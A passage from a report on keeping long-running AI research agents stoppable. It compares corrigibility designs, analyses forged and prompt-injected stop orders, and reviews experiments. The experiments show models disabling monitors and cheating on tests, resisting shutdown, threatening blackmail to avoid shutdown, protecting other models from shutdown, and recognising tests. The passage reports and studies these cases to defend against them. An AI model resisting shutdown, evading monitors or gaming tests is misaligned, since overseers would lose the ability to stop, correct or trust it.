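ε × C × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T − 1))

Here ε combines the errors in the learned utilities and in planning, C depends on the gaps between the weights, T is the number of rounds, and γ is the weight the agent gives the next round relative to the current one. The theorem's conditions can be met only if γ is below 1/11, which means the agent gives very little weight to anything beyond the current round. Even then, the bound grows more than elevenfold with each extra round, and over ten rounds it is more than 2.5 billion times the bound for one round.

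A second bound covers people gradually losing control even though the agent breaks no rule. After 100 rounds, it guarantees only that the chance of complete loss is at most 99.5%. The theorem also guarantees that people will benefit on average, but only if the worst safe step is as valuable as the best possible one, and in that case the permitted error is zero. These limits don't show that the agent would fail in practice, but they do mean that an operator can't use the theorem to justify a week-long run.

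The design has the clearest rule for delegation: every agent it creates inherits the same five utilities. A January 2026 version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* also penalises the agent for changing its own utilities. Nayebi proves that if an attacker changes them, no program can decide in every case whether the altered agent will ever misbehave, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

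The framework consists of proofs and suggestions for measuring each utility, with no tests on a trained agent. Nayebi says the suggested measures of honesty and impact work for conversations of about 4,000 tokens (a few thousand words), but that agents working for hours will need richer training data.

### The Corrigibility Transformation

Hudson starts with almost any goal and changes how the agent is rewarded for pursuing it. The method, first published in 2025, has four steps:

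1. Give the agent a free way to refuse changes to its goal, including shutdown. It then has no reason to spend effort on blocking them.
2. Estimate how much each action would achieve under the original goal if the agent refused all changes.
3. Reward the agent by that estimate, whether or not it really refuses, and add a small bonus for accepting.
4. Pay the reward when the agent chooses the action, before anything happens, and have it care only about that immediate reward.

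Suppose finishing a report is worth 10 to the agent. There is a 30% chance that the overseer will change the agent's goal before then, making the report worthless to it. Blocking her messages takes effort worth 1, and the bonus is 0.1.

| Agent's choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Continue and refuse changes | 10 | 10 |
| Continue and accept changes | 7 | 10.1 |
| Block messages and refuse changes | 9 | 9 |
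| Block messages and accept changes | 9 | 9.1 |

The transformed agent keeps working on the report and accepts any change that arrives. Hudson proves that it loses no performance as long as nobody requests a change, since it does the same work as before. The agent also has an incentive to let people interrupt it partway through an action. Unlike the off-switch game, the method doesn't require an agent that is already trying to serve people.

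The method does share a weakness with utility indifference. If blocking the overseer's messages saved effort worth 0.2, the transformed agent would block them, because doing so would score 10.3. Hudson acknowledges that the method doesn't discourage an agent from preventing changes when it loses no utility by doing so, so operators should ensure that disrupting the channel loses the agent at least a little utility. An agent might also prevent a shutdown as a side effect of its work.

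In a grid test, agents had to disable an unauthorised shutdown signal but accept an authorised one. Transformed agents usually did both, while agents with ordinary rewards, extra rewards for accepting, or a fixed rule to accept almost never did both.

Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating and warned them that a monitor would shut them down if it detected the cheating. When told they could disable the monitor, the models did so in 73% of runs, but this fell to 1% when the prompt described a transformed goal. They still cheated about 92% of the time, as the theory predicts, because the transformation leaves the original goal unchanged. The test changed only the prompt, so it is better evidence about how the models follow instructions than about an incentive produced by training.

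During a long run, the transformation depends on the agent's estimates of how much each action will eventually achieve. If these estimates are poor, the agent will choose poor actions, but it will still get the bonus for accepting a change. This makes the design more robust than reward uncertainty, whose incentive can disappear when the agent's beliefs are wrong.

To handle delegation, Hudson adds a penalty for creating agents that don't accept changes, and lets the main agent refuse changes on behalf of any agents it creates. This requires a list of the actions that create unsafe agents. As a temporary substitute, Hudson suggests listing any action that trains a neural network on a goal without this protection. An agent doing machine-learning research might take such actions many times a day.

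### Agents that want to be shut down

Some researchers have proposed making shutdown the agent's main goal. In 2016, Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter described an agent that shuts down as soon as it can. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson suggested giving an agent access to the off switch if it develops dangerous abilities, or in return for finishing a task.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops this idea into a safety valve for an agent whose main goal is to be shut down. The agent works inside two nested sandboxes, or restricted environments. The inner one is deliberately weak, so any dangerous ability should let the agent escape it and reach a shutdown button just outside. If the agent can't escape, it pursues its second goal, which is to be helpful. The button could be, for example, a web page that shuts the agent down when anyone visits it.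 An agent that gained unrestricted web access, or learned to manipulate a person into visiting the page, could then trigger the shutdown immediately.

Unlike an ordinary tripwire, this one gives the agent a reason to trigger it. Conitzer argues that people would never build a dangerous AI if four conditions held:

- every dangerous ability is preceded by a weaker one that opens the inner sandbox;
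- developers test an AI at that weaker level first;
- the AI immediately escapes and presses the button;
- developers then stop building stronger systems.

Conitzer calls these assumptions "rather strong" and presents the idea as an addition to other safety measures.

The valve is a poor fit for research agents. Many of them need the web, so the example page would shut them down on the first day. A long run also gives the agent more time to find a way out, and it might find one halfway through an irreversible job, after people have come to depend on it. Conitzer therefore recommends escape routes that an agent finds either immediately or never. The agent could also waste time looking for an exit, or create other agents to ensure its shutdown.

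### Comparing the designs

In the table below, "learning" means that the incentive lasts as the agent becomes more certain, "copying" means that an exact copy has the same incentive, and "delegation" means that the agent has a reason to pass the incentive on to different agents. A reply in the discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* concedes that Thornley's proposal does not guarantee delegation. The reply argues that copies would be neutral too, and that training a capable agent without neutrality would be hard to do unnoticed. This is less reassuring for a research agent that can call another company's model, which requires neither copying nor training.

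| Design | What the builder has to get right | Learning | Copying | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Exact compensation, and no gain from avoiding the switch | Yes, if the compensation keeps up | Yes, for the copy's own switch | No |
| Safe interruptibility | A learning rule that ignores interruptions, and an agent that doesn't model its own switch | Yes, but only for learning under that rule | Yes | No |
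| Thornley's neutral agents | Training that carries over from simple choices to long jobs | In theory; untested in long runs | Yes | No guarantee |
| Nayebi's ranked utilities | Accurate measures of all five, with large enough gaps between the weights | Yes, but the error bound soon becomes useless | Yes | Only to agents that inherit the utilities |
| Corrigibility Transformation | Good estimates of long-run value, and a channel that is costly to block | Yes | Yes, with the extension | Yes, with the extension and a complete list of unsafe actions |
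| Shutdown-seeking agents | An easy exit for every dangerous ability | The goal lasts, but the agent may learn to stop mid-job | Yes, but a copy may stop at a different time | No |

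## Guarding against forged stop and approval signals

Each of these designs protects people only if the agent can tell who sent an order. The off-switch game leaves out this problem, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a second human only as a possible extension.

Forged stops halt work that the overseer would have allowed, and they can destroy the agent's incentive to defer. When an approval is forged, the agent is still willing to wait, but harmful work that the overseer would have refused goes ahead.

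### How forgeries change the incentive

Take the disk-clearing job again, with a 90% chance of gaining 10, a 10% chance of losing 40 and an overseer who makes no mistakes. Suppose a forged stop reaches the agent on a share f of its proposals, and the agent can't distinguish it from a real one. The harmful jobs would have stopped anyway, but a share f of the good jobs now stop too, so waiting is worth

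9(1 − f)

Acting at once is still worth 5, so the agent gains by deferring only while f is below 4/9, or about 44%. If experience has lowered the chance of harm to 1%, deferring is worth 9.9(1 − f) and acting at once is worth 9.5, so the limit falls to about 4%. An attacker could make this agent disregard its overseer by forging a stop on one proposal in 24, once the agent had learned how common the forgeries were.

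Now suppose an attacker forges approvals for a share g of the harmful jobs. Waiting is worth

9 − 4g

Even if g is 100%, this equals the 5 that the agent would get by acting alone, so the agent never gains by not waiting. At 50%, one job in twenty does harm that the overseer would have prevented, but Δ is still 2, so an assessor who looked only at Δ would conclude that oversight was working.

Dable-Heath and colleagues come closest to modelling such an attacker, with a hostile human who always picks the worst option for the agent. If this person made a share q of the decisions on the disk job, waiting would be worth 9 − 13q, and the agent would stop deferring once q passed 31%, the same limit as for an overseer who makes honest mistakes. But an attacker can save a forgery for the decision where it would do the most damage, whereas honest mistakes are spread over many decisions.

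### Why an agent may ignore a genuine stop

Forged stops also make real ones less convincing. Suppose 10% of proposals receive a forged stop, and the agent gets a stop it can't authenticate.

| Chance of harm before the stop | Chance of harm after it | Value of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | −16 |
| 1% | 9% | +5 |

The agent that started at 10% obeys, but the one that started at 1% continues, even if the overseer really sent the order and has never been wrong. Most of the stops it receives are forgeries, so continuing isn't a malfunction. The more good work an agent has done, the easier it is for an attacker to make it ignore its overseer.

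Even imperfect authentication fixes this. If a check catches 95% of forgeries, only 0.5% of proposals receive a forged stop that passes. A stop that passes then raises the confident agent's estimate of harm from 1% to 67%. The agent obeys because continuing is worth about −23.

### An experiment with a signature check

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, gave seven language models a way to check who had sent a stop order. They took transcripts of agents at work, cut each off partway, inserted the order and recorded what the model did next. They used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (recorded sessions between developers and a coding agent). They planned 63,000 trials, testing every model with six wordings of the order at ten positions in each transcript.

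The agent's instructions identified the trusted operator by a fingerprint, a short code derived from the operator's cryptographic key. The agent could stop, postpone the shutdown or refuse it. It could also ask a controller outside its task environment to check the signature on the shutdown order, but it did not have to. The signature covered the full order, the task and the time of issue.

Models postponed, refused or kept working in 0.8% of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Biyani and colleagues also ran the two benchmarks without any check, and the published rates of non-compliance were mostly much higher. Qwen 3.8 27B's rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 11.7% to 47.5%, and Fable 5's rose from 0% to 23.0%.

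That comparison exaggerates the difference. A reply that neither stopped nor continued the work counted as non-compliance only in the runs without the check. The appendices give the share of orders that each model obeyed, which allows a fairer comparison.

| Model | SWE-bench: published rate with check | SWE-bench: failed to stop, with / without | Terminal-Bench: published rate with check | Terminal-Bench: failed to stop, with / without |
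|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 2.6% / 8.7% | 11.7% | 26.1% / 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 12.4% / 16.0% | 8.5% | 28.5% / 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.7% / 11.0% | 3.9% | 5.9% / 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 0.8% / 6.7% | 1.1% | 1.2% / 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.6% / 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% / 3.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 2.9% / 3.7% | 0.0% | 6.1% / 23.0% |

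Most models still did better with the check, but DeepSeek did far worse on Terminal-Bench. Some of its failures may have been badly formatted replies, since the protocol accepted only certain commands. Even in those cases, the agent wouldn't have confirmed to an operator that it was stopping.

Even this comparison doesn't isolate the value of the check, because the orders in the main runs also included a line describing them as signed and verifiable. GPT-5.6-Sol obeyed nearly every order on Terminal-Bench but verified only 7% of them. It may have stopped because of that line, which an attacker can also include in a forged order.

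**Planted stops.** Biyani and colleagues also tested prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an agent reads. They put a stop order in files and query results that the agents read during Terminal-Bench tasks. The order claimed that a human overseer had requested an emergency halt, and the agents had no way to check it. The table compares these runs with the roughly 50 in which each model received a genuine order with the same wording.

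| Model | Stopped for the planted order | Stopped for the genuine order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 of 32 | 100% |
| Grok 4.6 | 15 of 32 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 12 of 32 | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 5 of 32 | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 of 32 | 100% |
| Fable 5 | 1 of 32 | 96% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0 of 32 | 82% |

Biyani and colleagues conclude that agents without a way to verify orders can ignore more planted ones only by also ignoring more genuine ones. That fits Gemini and Qwen, but Fable 5 obeyed almost every genuine order with this wording and ignored almost every planted one, so it must have used something in the context to tell them apart. An attacker could learn to imitate that context. The samples are also small, so Gemini's true rate could be anywhere from about 64% to 93%, and Qwen's could be as high as 10%.

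Some agents confirmed that an order was genuine and still didn't stop. The published rates imply roughly 300 such cases among about 40,000 verified orders, or under 1%, but Qwen did this with 5.4% of the orders it verified on SWE-chat. Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". Signatures can't prevent this, because the agent has already verified the order and puts finishing its task first. Other cases look more like confusion. In 18.5% of the SWE-chat failures that had a labelled reason, the agent agreed to stop but used the command for postponing.

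The wording and timing of the order also mattered. Without the check, agents failed to stop for 31% of token-budget warnings on Terminal-Bench, compared with 3% of orders from a human overseer. Kimi responded to one budget warning by hurrying. DeepSeek's non-compliance on SWE-bench rose from 1.6% for orders near the start of a transcript to 6.1% for those near the end. Qwen's non-compliance on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6% to 2.9% over the same span, largely because it treated fewer of the later orders as suspicious.

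No trial used a forged signature or approval. Every order in the main runs was genuine, and every completed check on the two benchmarks confirmed this, although a few agents claimed they refused because a check had failed. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether these models would check a forgery, see the check fail and respond correctly.

The experiment has other limits for someone running a research agent:

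- All the tasks were software engineering. Biyani and colleagues list scientific workflows and open-ended research as untested.
- Each trial recorded the response to one order in a replayed transcript. No commands ran, and a reply agreeing to stop doesn't show that a process would have ended.
- The agents had no chance to prevent an order from being sent, so one that manipulated its operator into never sending an order would have scored perfectly.
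- The planted orders were simple. Attackers who refine their messages would probably do better.
- The models may have recognised a test. On a scale from 0 (real use) to 1 (a test), two other language models gave the benchmark transcripts about 0.95 and 0.98. SWE-chat transcripts averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 that the judges gave to transcripts from real deployments.

### Signing and dating every order

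An order should name the agent, the job and the exact action, and include the time and a single-use number. The overseer's signature should cover all of these. If it covered only the word "approved", an attacker could attach it to a different command. Without the time and number, an attacker could replay Monday's approval on Thursday.

Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, designed a signed record for an agent that has halted and needs permission to resume. The system records why the agent halted and what it had been doing. A named person then adds her decision and reasons and signs the whole record, so changing any part of it invalidates the signature. Fernandez tried nine kinds of attack on 200 signed records, and the checking software caught them all. Working cryptography should achieve that, so the result is mainly evidence that the code is correct.

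Signing takes the overseer little time. At ten seconds each, the 200 referrals in the earlier monthly budget would add about half an hour to 33 hours of review. Deciding how long an approval should last is harder. *HDP* (2026), a protocol for recording who authorised an agent, relies on approvals that expire quickly. It describes an alternative in which the agent checks a central list of withdrawn approvals before every action. If an agent acts every two seconds, a 15-minute approval could cover another 450 actions after the overseer changes her mind. Checking the list would prevent this but require 450 lookups, and the agent couldn't work while the list was offline.

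A valid signature shows who gave an order but not whether the signer understood it. The evidence in Fernandez's record comes from the system itself, so a faulty agent could describe a harmful job as routine and get her genuine approval. She should sign the exact command that will run, not the agent's description of it.

### Keeping the keys out of the agent's reach

If the agent can use the overseer's key, it can approve its own work. An agent that administers a cluster may be able to read every file on the overseer's computer, so her key belongs on a separate device that signs only when she presses a button. The device costs money, and signing has to wait whenever she doesn't have it with her.

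The agent also mustn't be able to change the list of people whose signatures count. In Fernandez's design, the running system can read this list but not edit it, and any change needs its own signed decision. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of exploratory attacks on working agents, describes an agent that followed a document an outsider could edit. The outsider persuaded the agent to help write this "constitution" and keep a link to it in its memory file, then added a "security test day" on which the agent was to make other agents shut down. When somebody reminded it of the date, the agent tried to do so. If an agent keeps the trusted key's fingerprint in its notes, an attacker could replace the fingerprint in a similar way.

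Fernandez's basic protocol offers no protection against a stolen key. An extended version requires signatures from several people, and in 2,000 simulated attempts with one stolen key, none got past a two-signature rule. That rule suits irreversible actions but works poorly for stops. If two overseers each answer at night half the time, independently of each other, a stop that needs both signatures will succeed 25% of the time, compared with 75% for a stop that needs either one. An operator could therefore require two signatures to approve a deletion and one to stop it. The second key still adds little protection if the agent administers both computers that hold the keys.

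### Giving orders their own channel

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that gives every instruction an authority level, which determines what the model should follow when instructions conflict. The model has to identify where an instruction came from before it can apply the right level.

A language model receives everything as one stream of text, with labels marking what comes from the user, the tools and other sources. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that models identify the source of a passage by how it sounds, not by its label. When they inserted fabricated reasoning into prompts and tool output, leading models took it for their own. These attacks succeeded 60% of the time, but hardly ever worked without the fabricated reasoning. The degree of confusion measured inside a model before it wrote anything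 predicted whether an attack would succeed. A forged approval might therefore work best if it read like the agent's own recollection that the overseer had agreed.

An operator should therefore have software outside the model receive and check each order. *A2AS* (2025) proposes a partial version, in which software attaches a code to each prompt, computed from the prompt's origin and content. If the code doesn't match, the software can reject the prompt before the model reads it. A stop sent through a fully separate channel can also cut off the agent's tools, whether or not the model treats it as genuine.

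A new chat window doesn't count as a separate channel. In another case from *Agents of Chaos*, an impostor copied the owner's display name. In their existing chat, the agent noticed that the account number was wrong and refused. When the impostor opened a new private chat, the agent accepted the name and went along with requests to shut down, delete its files and hand over administrative access. These are single cases, so they don't show how often such attacks work.

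A separate channel takes engineering time, and an attacker can still block it. Signing stop orders doesn't help the agent detect one that never arrived. The remedy is to let the agent's access lapse unless it receives a signed all-clear at a fixed interval, such as every ten minutes. Blocking a stop order then delays the stop by at most ten minutes. A network fault will also halt the agent, which is acceptable only if halting is safe.

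### Pausing on an unverified stop

Some genuine stop signals will fail the agent's check because overseers lose devices and clocks drift. When a stop signal fails, the agent should pause at the next safe point while someone asks the overseer about it through the separate channel, instead of assuming the signal is forged and carrying on.

Pausing makes sense even when the agent has no way to authenticate a stop signal. The agent in the earlier example puts the chance of harm at 1% and faces forged stops on 10% of its proposals. After a stop, continuing is worth 5.4, abandoning the job is worth 0, and pausing until somebody confirms whether the stop is genuine is worth 9.1 minus the loss from the delay. Pausing is therefore best as long as that loss is less than 3.7. If a gain of 10 means ten hours saved, the overseer has about three hours and 40 minutes to reply.

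The drawback is that anyone who can reach the agent can interrupt it. Perez points out that anyone near an escalator can stop it without cause, and that a sudden stop can injure riders. Ten forged stops a day, each causing a half-hour pause, would lose five hours of work. The operator should trace and block the sender rather than teach the agent to ignore such messages, which would recreate the original problem. Where pausing is dangerous, as with a reaction that needs cooling, the agent has to finish the safe shutdown sequence first, and an attacker may still be able to ruin the experiment.

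### Refusing to act on an unverified approval

The incentive does not protect against forged approvals here. Suppose an attacker forges approvals for half the harmful disk jobs. An approval then lowers the agent's estimate of the chance of harm from 10% to about 5%, and acting on it is worth 7.4. If the attacker forges approvals for every harmful job, the agent learns nothing from an approval, but acting is still worth 5. An agent that calculates expected values would therefore act on an unauthenticated approval however many were forged.

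The operator needs a fixed rule, enforced by the software that carries out the agent's commands. This software should run a command that needs approval only if it finds a valid signature for that exact command. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) extends this to delegated work. Each instruction that an agent writes carries the signature of the instruction it came from and cannot have broader permissions than that instruction. If the original instruction forbids access to passwords, the software refuses that access even if a later agent asks for it.

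Some good jobs will wait unnecessarily. If 5% of genuine approvals fail the check and nobody resends them, the disk job loses 0.45 on average. If the overseer resends them, the only loss is the delay.

The rule covers only actions that need approval. If the agent decides which those are, an attacker just has to persuade it that a deletion is routine, so the software should decide from the command itself. The overseer may also sign requests without thinking. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists approval fatigue and automation bias (trusting a machine's output too readily) as weaknesses of systems that keep a person in the loop. An attacker who can't forge the overseer's signature might send her so many requests that she stops reading them.

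### When relying on the incentive is unsafe

*The Veto Variable* warns that nobody can infer both what a person wants and how rational she is from her behaviour without making further assumptions. An agent has the same difficulty with an unexpected refusal, because the overseer may want something new, she may have made a mistake, or somebody else may have sent the refusal.

To distinguish these, the operator needs a record of the orders the overseer sent and another of the orders the agent received, neither of which the agent can edit. An order recorded as received but not sent is probably a forgery. One recorded as sent but not received was blocked or lost, and one received twice may be a replay. Comparing the records and sampling the outcomes can expose each of the conditions below.

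| Unsafe condition | What happens | Signs in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Forged stops are common for the level of risk | Above 44% at a 10% chance of harm, or 4% at 1%, the agent gains by ignoring stops | Stops that she never sent, and work continuing after unverified stops |
| The agent acts on orders without checking them | Forgeries work as well as genuine orders | No check between an order and the agent's response |
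| The agent can use or replace the trusted keys | It can approve its own work | Signatures made while she was away, or unexplained changes to the key list |
| The agent underestimates the risk | It stops deferring too soon | Actions that it rated at 1% do harm more than 1% of the time |
| The overseer's decisions don't depend on the harm | The agent learns nothing by asking | Approvals within seconds, and similar refusal rates for harmful and harmless jobs |
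| Waiting loses more than the agent gains by it | The agent goes ahead alone | Fewer questions when replies are slow, with no change in the work |
| The agent can find the answer elsewhere | It may act on its own conclusion | A refusal, then a search, then the same result by another route |
| Somebody can block her orders | A stop has no effect | Orders in her record that are missing from the agent's |
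| The agent delegates to agents outside these rules | The work continues after a stop | Activity after the stop, or actions that nobody can trace to her approval |

Few deployed agents produce records this reliable. *HDP* cites a 2025 survey in which only one of 30 agent systems, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that two of four vendors sign a model's tool calls. The signature lets the provider confirm which model made a call and that nobody has altered it, but outside investigators can't yet verify this independently. Where signing isn't available, the operator can at least send logs to an account that the agent can't write to. *A2AS* also suggests recording in full any request that fails its check, which would preserve evidence of an attack without storing everything.

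Clean logs are weaker evidence about forgery than about the other conditions, because attackers choose when to strike. If forged stops arrived at random, about 75 proposals without one would give 95% confidence that the rate was below 4%. But an attacker may wait through those 75 proposals and forge an order on the next, when the agent is about to delete something irreplaceable.

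## Testing whether the agent stops

Signatures and logs can confirm that a genuine stop order reached the agent, but the operator still has to find out how the agent responds. The easiest thing to test is whether it obeys the order. The operator also needs to know whether the agent would try to keep people from sending one, and whether it has any incentive to obey orders and let people send them.

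### What obedience leaves open

Thorstad lists stopping on request and not trying to prevent requests as separate requirements. If a research agent obeys all 300 stop orders in a test, but the testers chose when to send them and nothing the agent did could change that, the test covers only the first requirement. In a real deployment, the overseer may decide whether to send an order based on reports the agent wrote, so an agent that makes a failing experiment look successful might never receive one.

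Thorstad recounts a case of prevention from Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4, the company's report on how it tested the model. The model inferred from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Nobody had sent a stop order, so a test that only counted responses to orders would have missed the threat.

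To test whether the agent tries to prevent a stop, testers have to give it some influence over the decision. Biyani and colleagues suggest putting the shutdown mechanism inside the agent's working environment. A simpler test uses the daily report. The testers plant one fault that would make the overseer stop the run if she knew about it, and an equally visible one that wouldn't. An agent that reports neither may just write poor reports, but one that keeps leaving out only the first is probably protecting the run. If five reports each omit one of the two faults, the chance that a careless agent would omit the first every time is only about 3%.

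An incentive is harder to detect, because testers have to see the agent's choices change when Δ does. In the disk-clearing example, acting at once is worth 5. Waiting is worth about 8.4 if the overseer is wrong 5% of the time, 5.8 if she is wrong 25% of the time, and 3.2 at 45%. An agent with an off-switch incentive should therefore wait for the first two overseers and act without waiting for the third. It has to believe the error rates, so the testers should show it a record of each overseer's past decisions.

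An agent that waits for all three is probably following a trained habit. The habit may well make it safer, but the operator can't then cite the incentive as the reason it waits. This means an agent can demonstrate the incentive only by also showing when it would go ahead without permission.

Other researchers have tried to isolate a model's bias towards its own survival. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a model the benchmark scores of an AI system in use and of a better replacement, then asks which to keep. The model answers once in the role of the system in use, once as the replacement, and once in a neutral role as a control. If it favours the system in use only when playing that role, the scores can't explain its answer.

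This method can expose a bias but not its cause. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), which has a small model choose between KEEP and STOP in invented scenarios, cautions that a preference for KEEP doesn't show a self-preservation motive. Picking a word is also very different from interfering with a switch during a week of work.

### The maths-problem experiment

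In a 2026 paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish tested thirteen models in a setting where the models could interfere with being shut down. In the experiment, which Thorstad describes in detail, each model solved a series of maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, it received a notice that requesting the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

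Schlatter and colleagues then told the models to comply with shutdown. GPT-5's resistance fell to 0% and o3's to 2%, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. When they also told Grok 4 to allow the shutdown even if this interrupted its task, its rate fell only to 67%. It fell to 2% when they told it that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, investigated an earlier version of this experiment in 2025. They argued that the models faced two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and couldn't tell which mattered more. When they made the priority clear and explained how to comply, resistance disappeared in all three models they tested. It stayed at zero when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them. The models also complied when the shutdown came after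 the last problem, which suggests they had resisted in order to finish the task rather than to protect themselves.

That is less reassuring for a long deployment than it sounds, because a research agent nearly always has an unfinished task. The coffee robot also disables its switch only to finish its task. An explicit instruction may remove this reasoning or only outweigh it, and the experiments can't show which. But if a plain instruction reliably outweighs it, the operator can include one. The practical disagreement is about how well such an instruction works in situations its author didn't foresee.

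Thorstad gives four reasons why little follows from Schlatter and colleagues' results about whether people could stop an AI that was about to cause a catastrophe:

- The task involved no catastrophe, or even significant harm.
- It was one study of one task.
- The problem lay largely with Grok 4, one model out of thirteen.
- Clearer instructions removed it in Rajamanoharan and Nanda's tests.

The first reason matters little for ordinary jobs. The second is the strongest, because nobody can use an agent's response to a stop order during a maths quiz to predict its response in the second week of a job. The third holds only for models instructed to comply, because without that instruction GPT-5 and o3 resisted about as often as Grok 4 did.

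A later model in the same family, Grok 4.6, obeyed more than 99% of genuine orders in Biyani and colleagues' main runs. The two tests differ too much to show that xAI fixed the problem, but operators shouldn't assume that a result for one version or test will hold for another.

A wider review supports some of Thorstad's caution. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies on whether they measured what they claimed to, covered all of it, and would generalise to real use. They rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the behaviour. No study scored well on generalising to real use. The reviewers chose studies partly for their influence, which they warn favours striking results. But most of the weakness in the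 evidence comes from flaws in the tests, so the review doesn't show that models are safe. It covers models only up to mid-2025.

### Models that protect other models

An agent may also have to stop another agent, or report that somebody should. Yujin Potter and colleagues at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested seven leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. In these tests, following an order would shut down a second AI, as Toback explains in *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (2026). Axios reports in *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) that some models protected the second AI, although nobody had told them to and doing so conflicted with their assigned task.

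The researchers call this "peer preservation". They suggest it might reflect a general aversion to harming other agents or "something resembling AI solidarity", as Fortune (2026) reports. The agent might also be reluctant to destroy anything valuable. To check, a tester could order it to delete something other than a model that is equally hard to replace, such as the only copy of a dataset. Whatever the cause, the researchers warn that agents supervising other agents could become reluctant to recommend shutdowns or flag failures.

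Thilo Hagendorff's team at the University of Stuttgart, with researchers at Oxford, ran a similar study on 17 models. In 38.3% of runs, agents interfered with the shutdown of another agent, compared with 8.4% in control runs, according to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), which relays a report by Golem.de. (The headline of Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Stuttgarter Forscher Thilo Hagendorff entdeckt* (2026) has the agents sabotaging their *own* shutdown, which is a different claim.)

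The agents had nothing to finish. The researchers only asked them to explore their environment, so the unfinished task that seems to explain the maths results can't explain these. Several changes to the set-up affected how often agents interfered:

| Change | Effect on interference |
|---|---|
| More agents | More frequent |
| A more final shutdown | More frequent |
| An explicit ban on interfering | Less frequent, but not eliminated |
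| An unfamiliar agent as the target | Less frequent |
| Shutdown presented as routine | Much less frequent |
| A task unrelated to the shutdown | Almost none |
| A task that itself triggers the shutdown | Frequent again |

The 38.3% figure is therefore a poor estimate for a research agent busy with its own experiments. It may be more relevant to an agent that administers a computing cluster, whose ordinary duties include ending other agents' jobs. An operator can avoid much of the problem by giving that duty to conventional software. The results also suggest describing shutdowns as routine, with work saved and a restart to follow, as long as that is true.

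### When a model recognises a test

A model that can distinguish a test from real work might behave better in the test. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model recognizes tests and reasons about grading at significant rates, and that it doesn't always put this into words. It also reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that internal measurements suggest the model is aware that these actions are transgressive. Both findings give an operator testing stop orders a reason to check more than the model's own account of what it is doing.

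Counting the runs in which a model says it suspects a test doesn't reliably show how often it recognises one, because a lower count may just mean that the model has stopped commenting. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced suspicion significantly more often than earlier models. Claude Opus 4.6 voiced it less often than its predecessor, but the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's admission that the model could often recognise a test without mentioning it.

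The system cards are better evidence about whether a current model recognises tests than the work of Uuk and colleagues, who reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They rated situational awareness (roughly, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) as "weakly implausible". That rating covers older models and a broader property, which is hard to separate from memorised facts. It also depends more than their other ratings on how strictly the reviewers score each study.

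Suppose an agent recognises 95% of tests and always obeys in those. If 300 trials without a failure show that its overall failure rate is below 1%, it could still fail up to 20% of the tests it doesn't recognise, because those are only a twentieth of the total. If it recognises 80% of tests, that limit falls to 5%. The operator rarely knows what share of tests the agent recognises, so a clean result on obviously artificial tests should count for little.

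A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is. Rajamanoharan and Nanda saw signs in Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning that it thought the shutdown notice was a trick and the real puzzle was to finish the problems anyway. It might have complied with the same notice in a setting it believed was real.

The stop order itself may reveal the test. In Biyani and colleagues' recorded developer sessions, outside judges scored how much the transcripts looked like a test, and the average score rose from 0.43 to 0.79 once the shutdown exchange was included. An operator can reduce this effect by making real stops a normal part of the work. If ten agents each receive two real stop orders a day for two weeks, the operator gets 280 results. The orders should come at irregular times, but only when stopping is safe, and each one takes up some working time. These drills measure how the agent responds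 to temporary, routine stops, which it is probably least likely to resist, so the operator needs separate tests for permanent ones.

### A test plan for a run of several weeks

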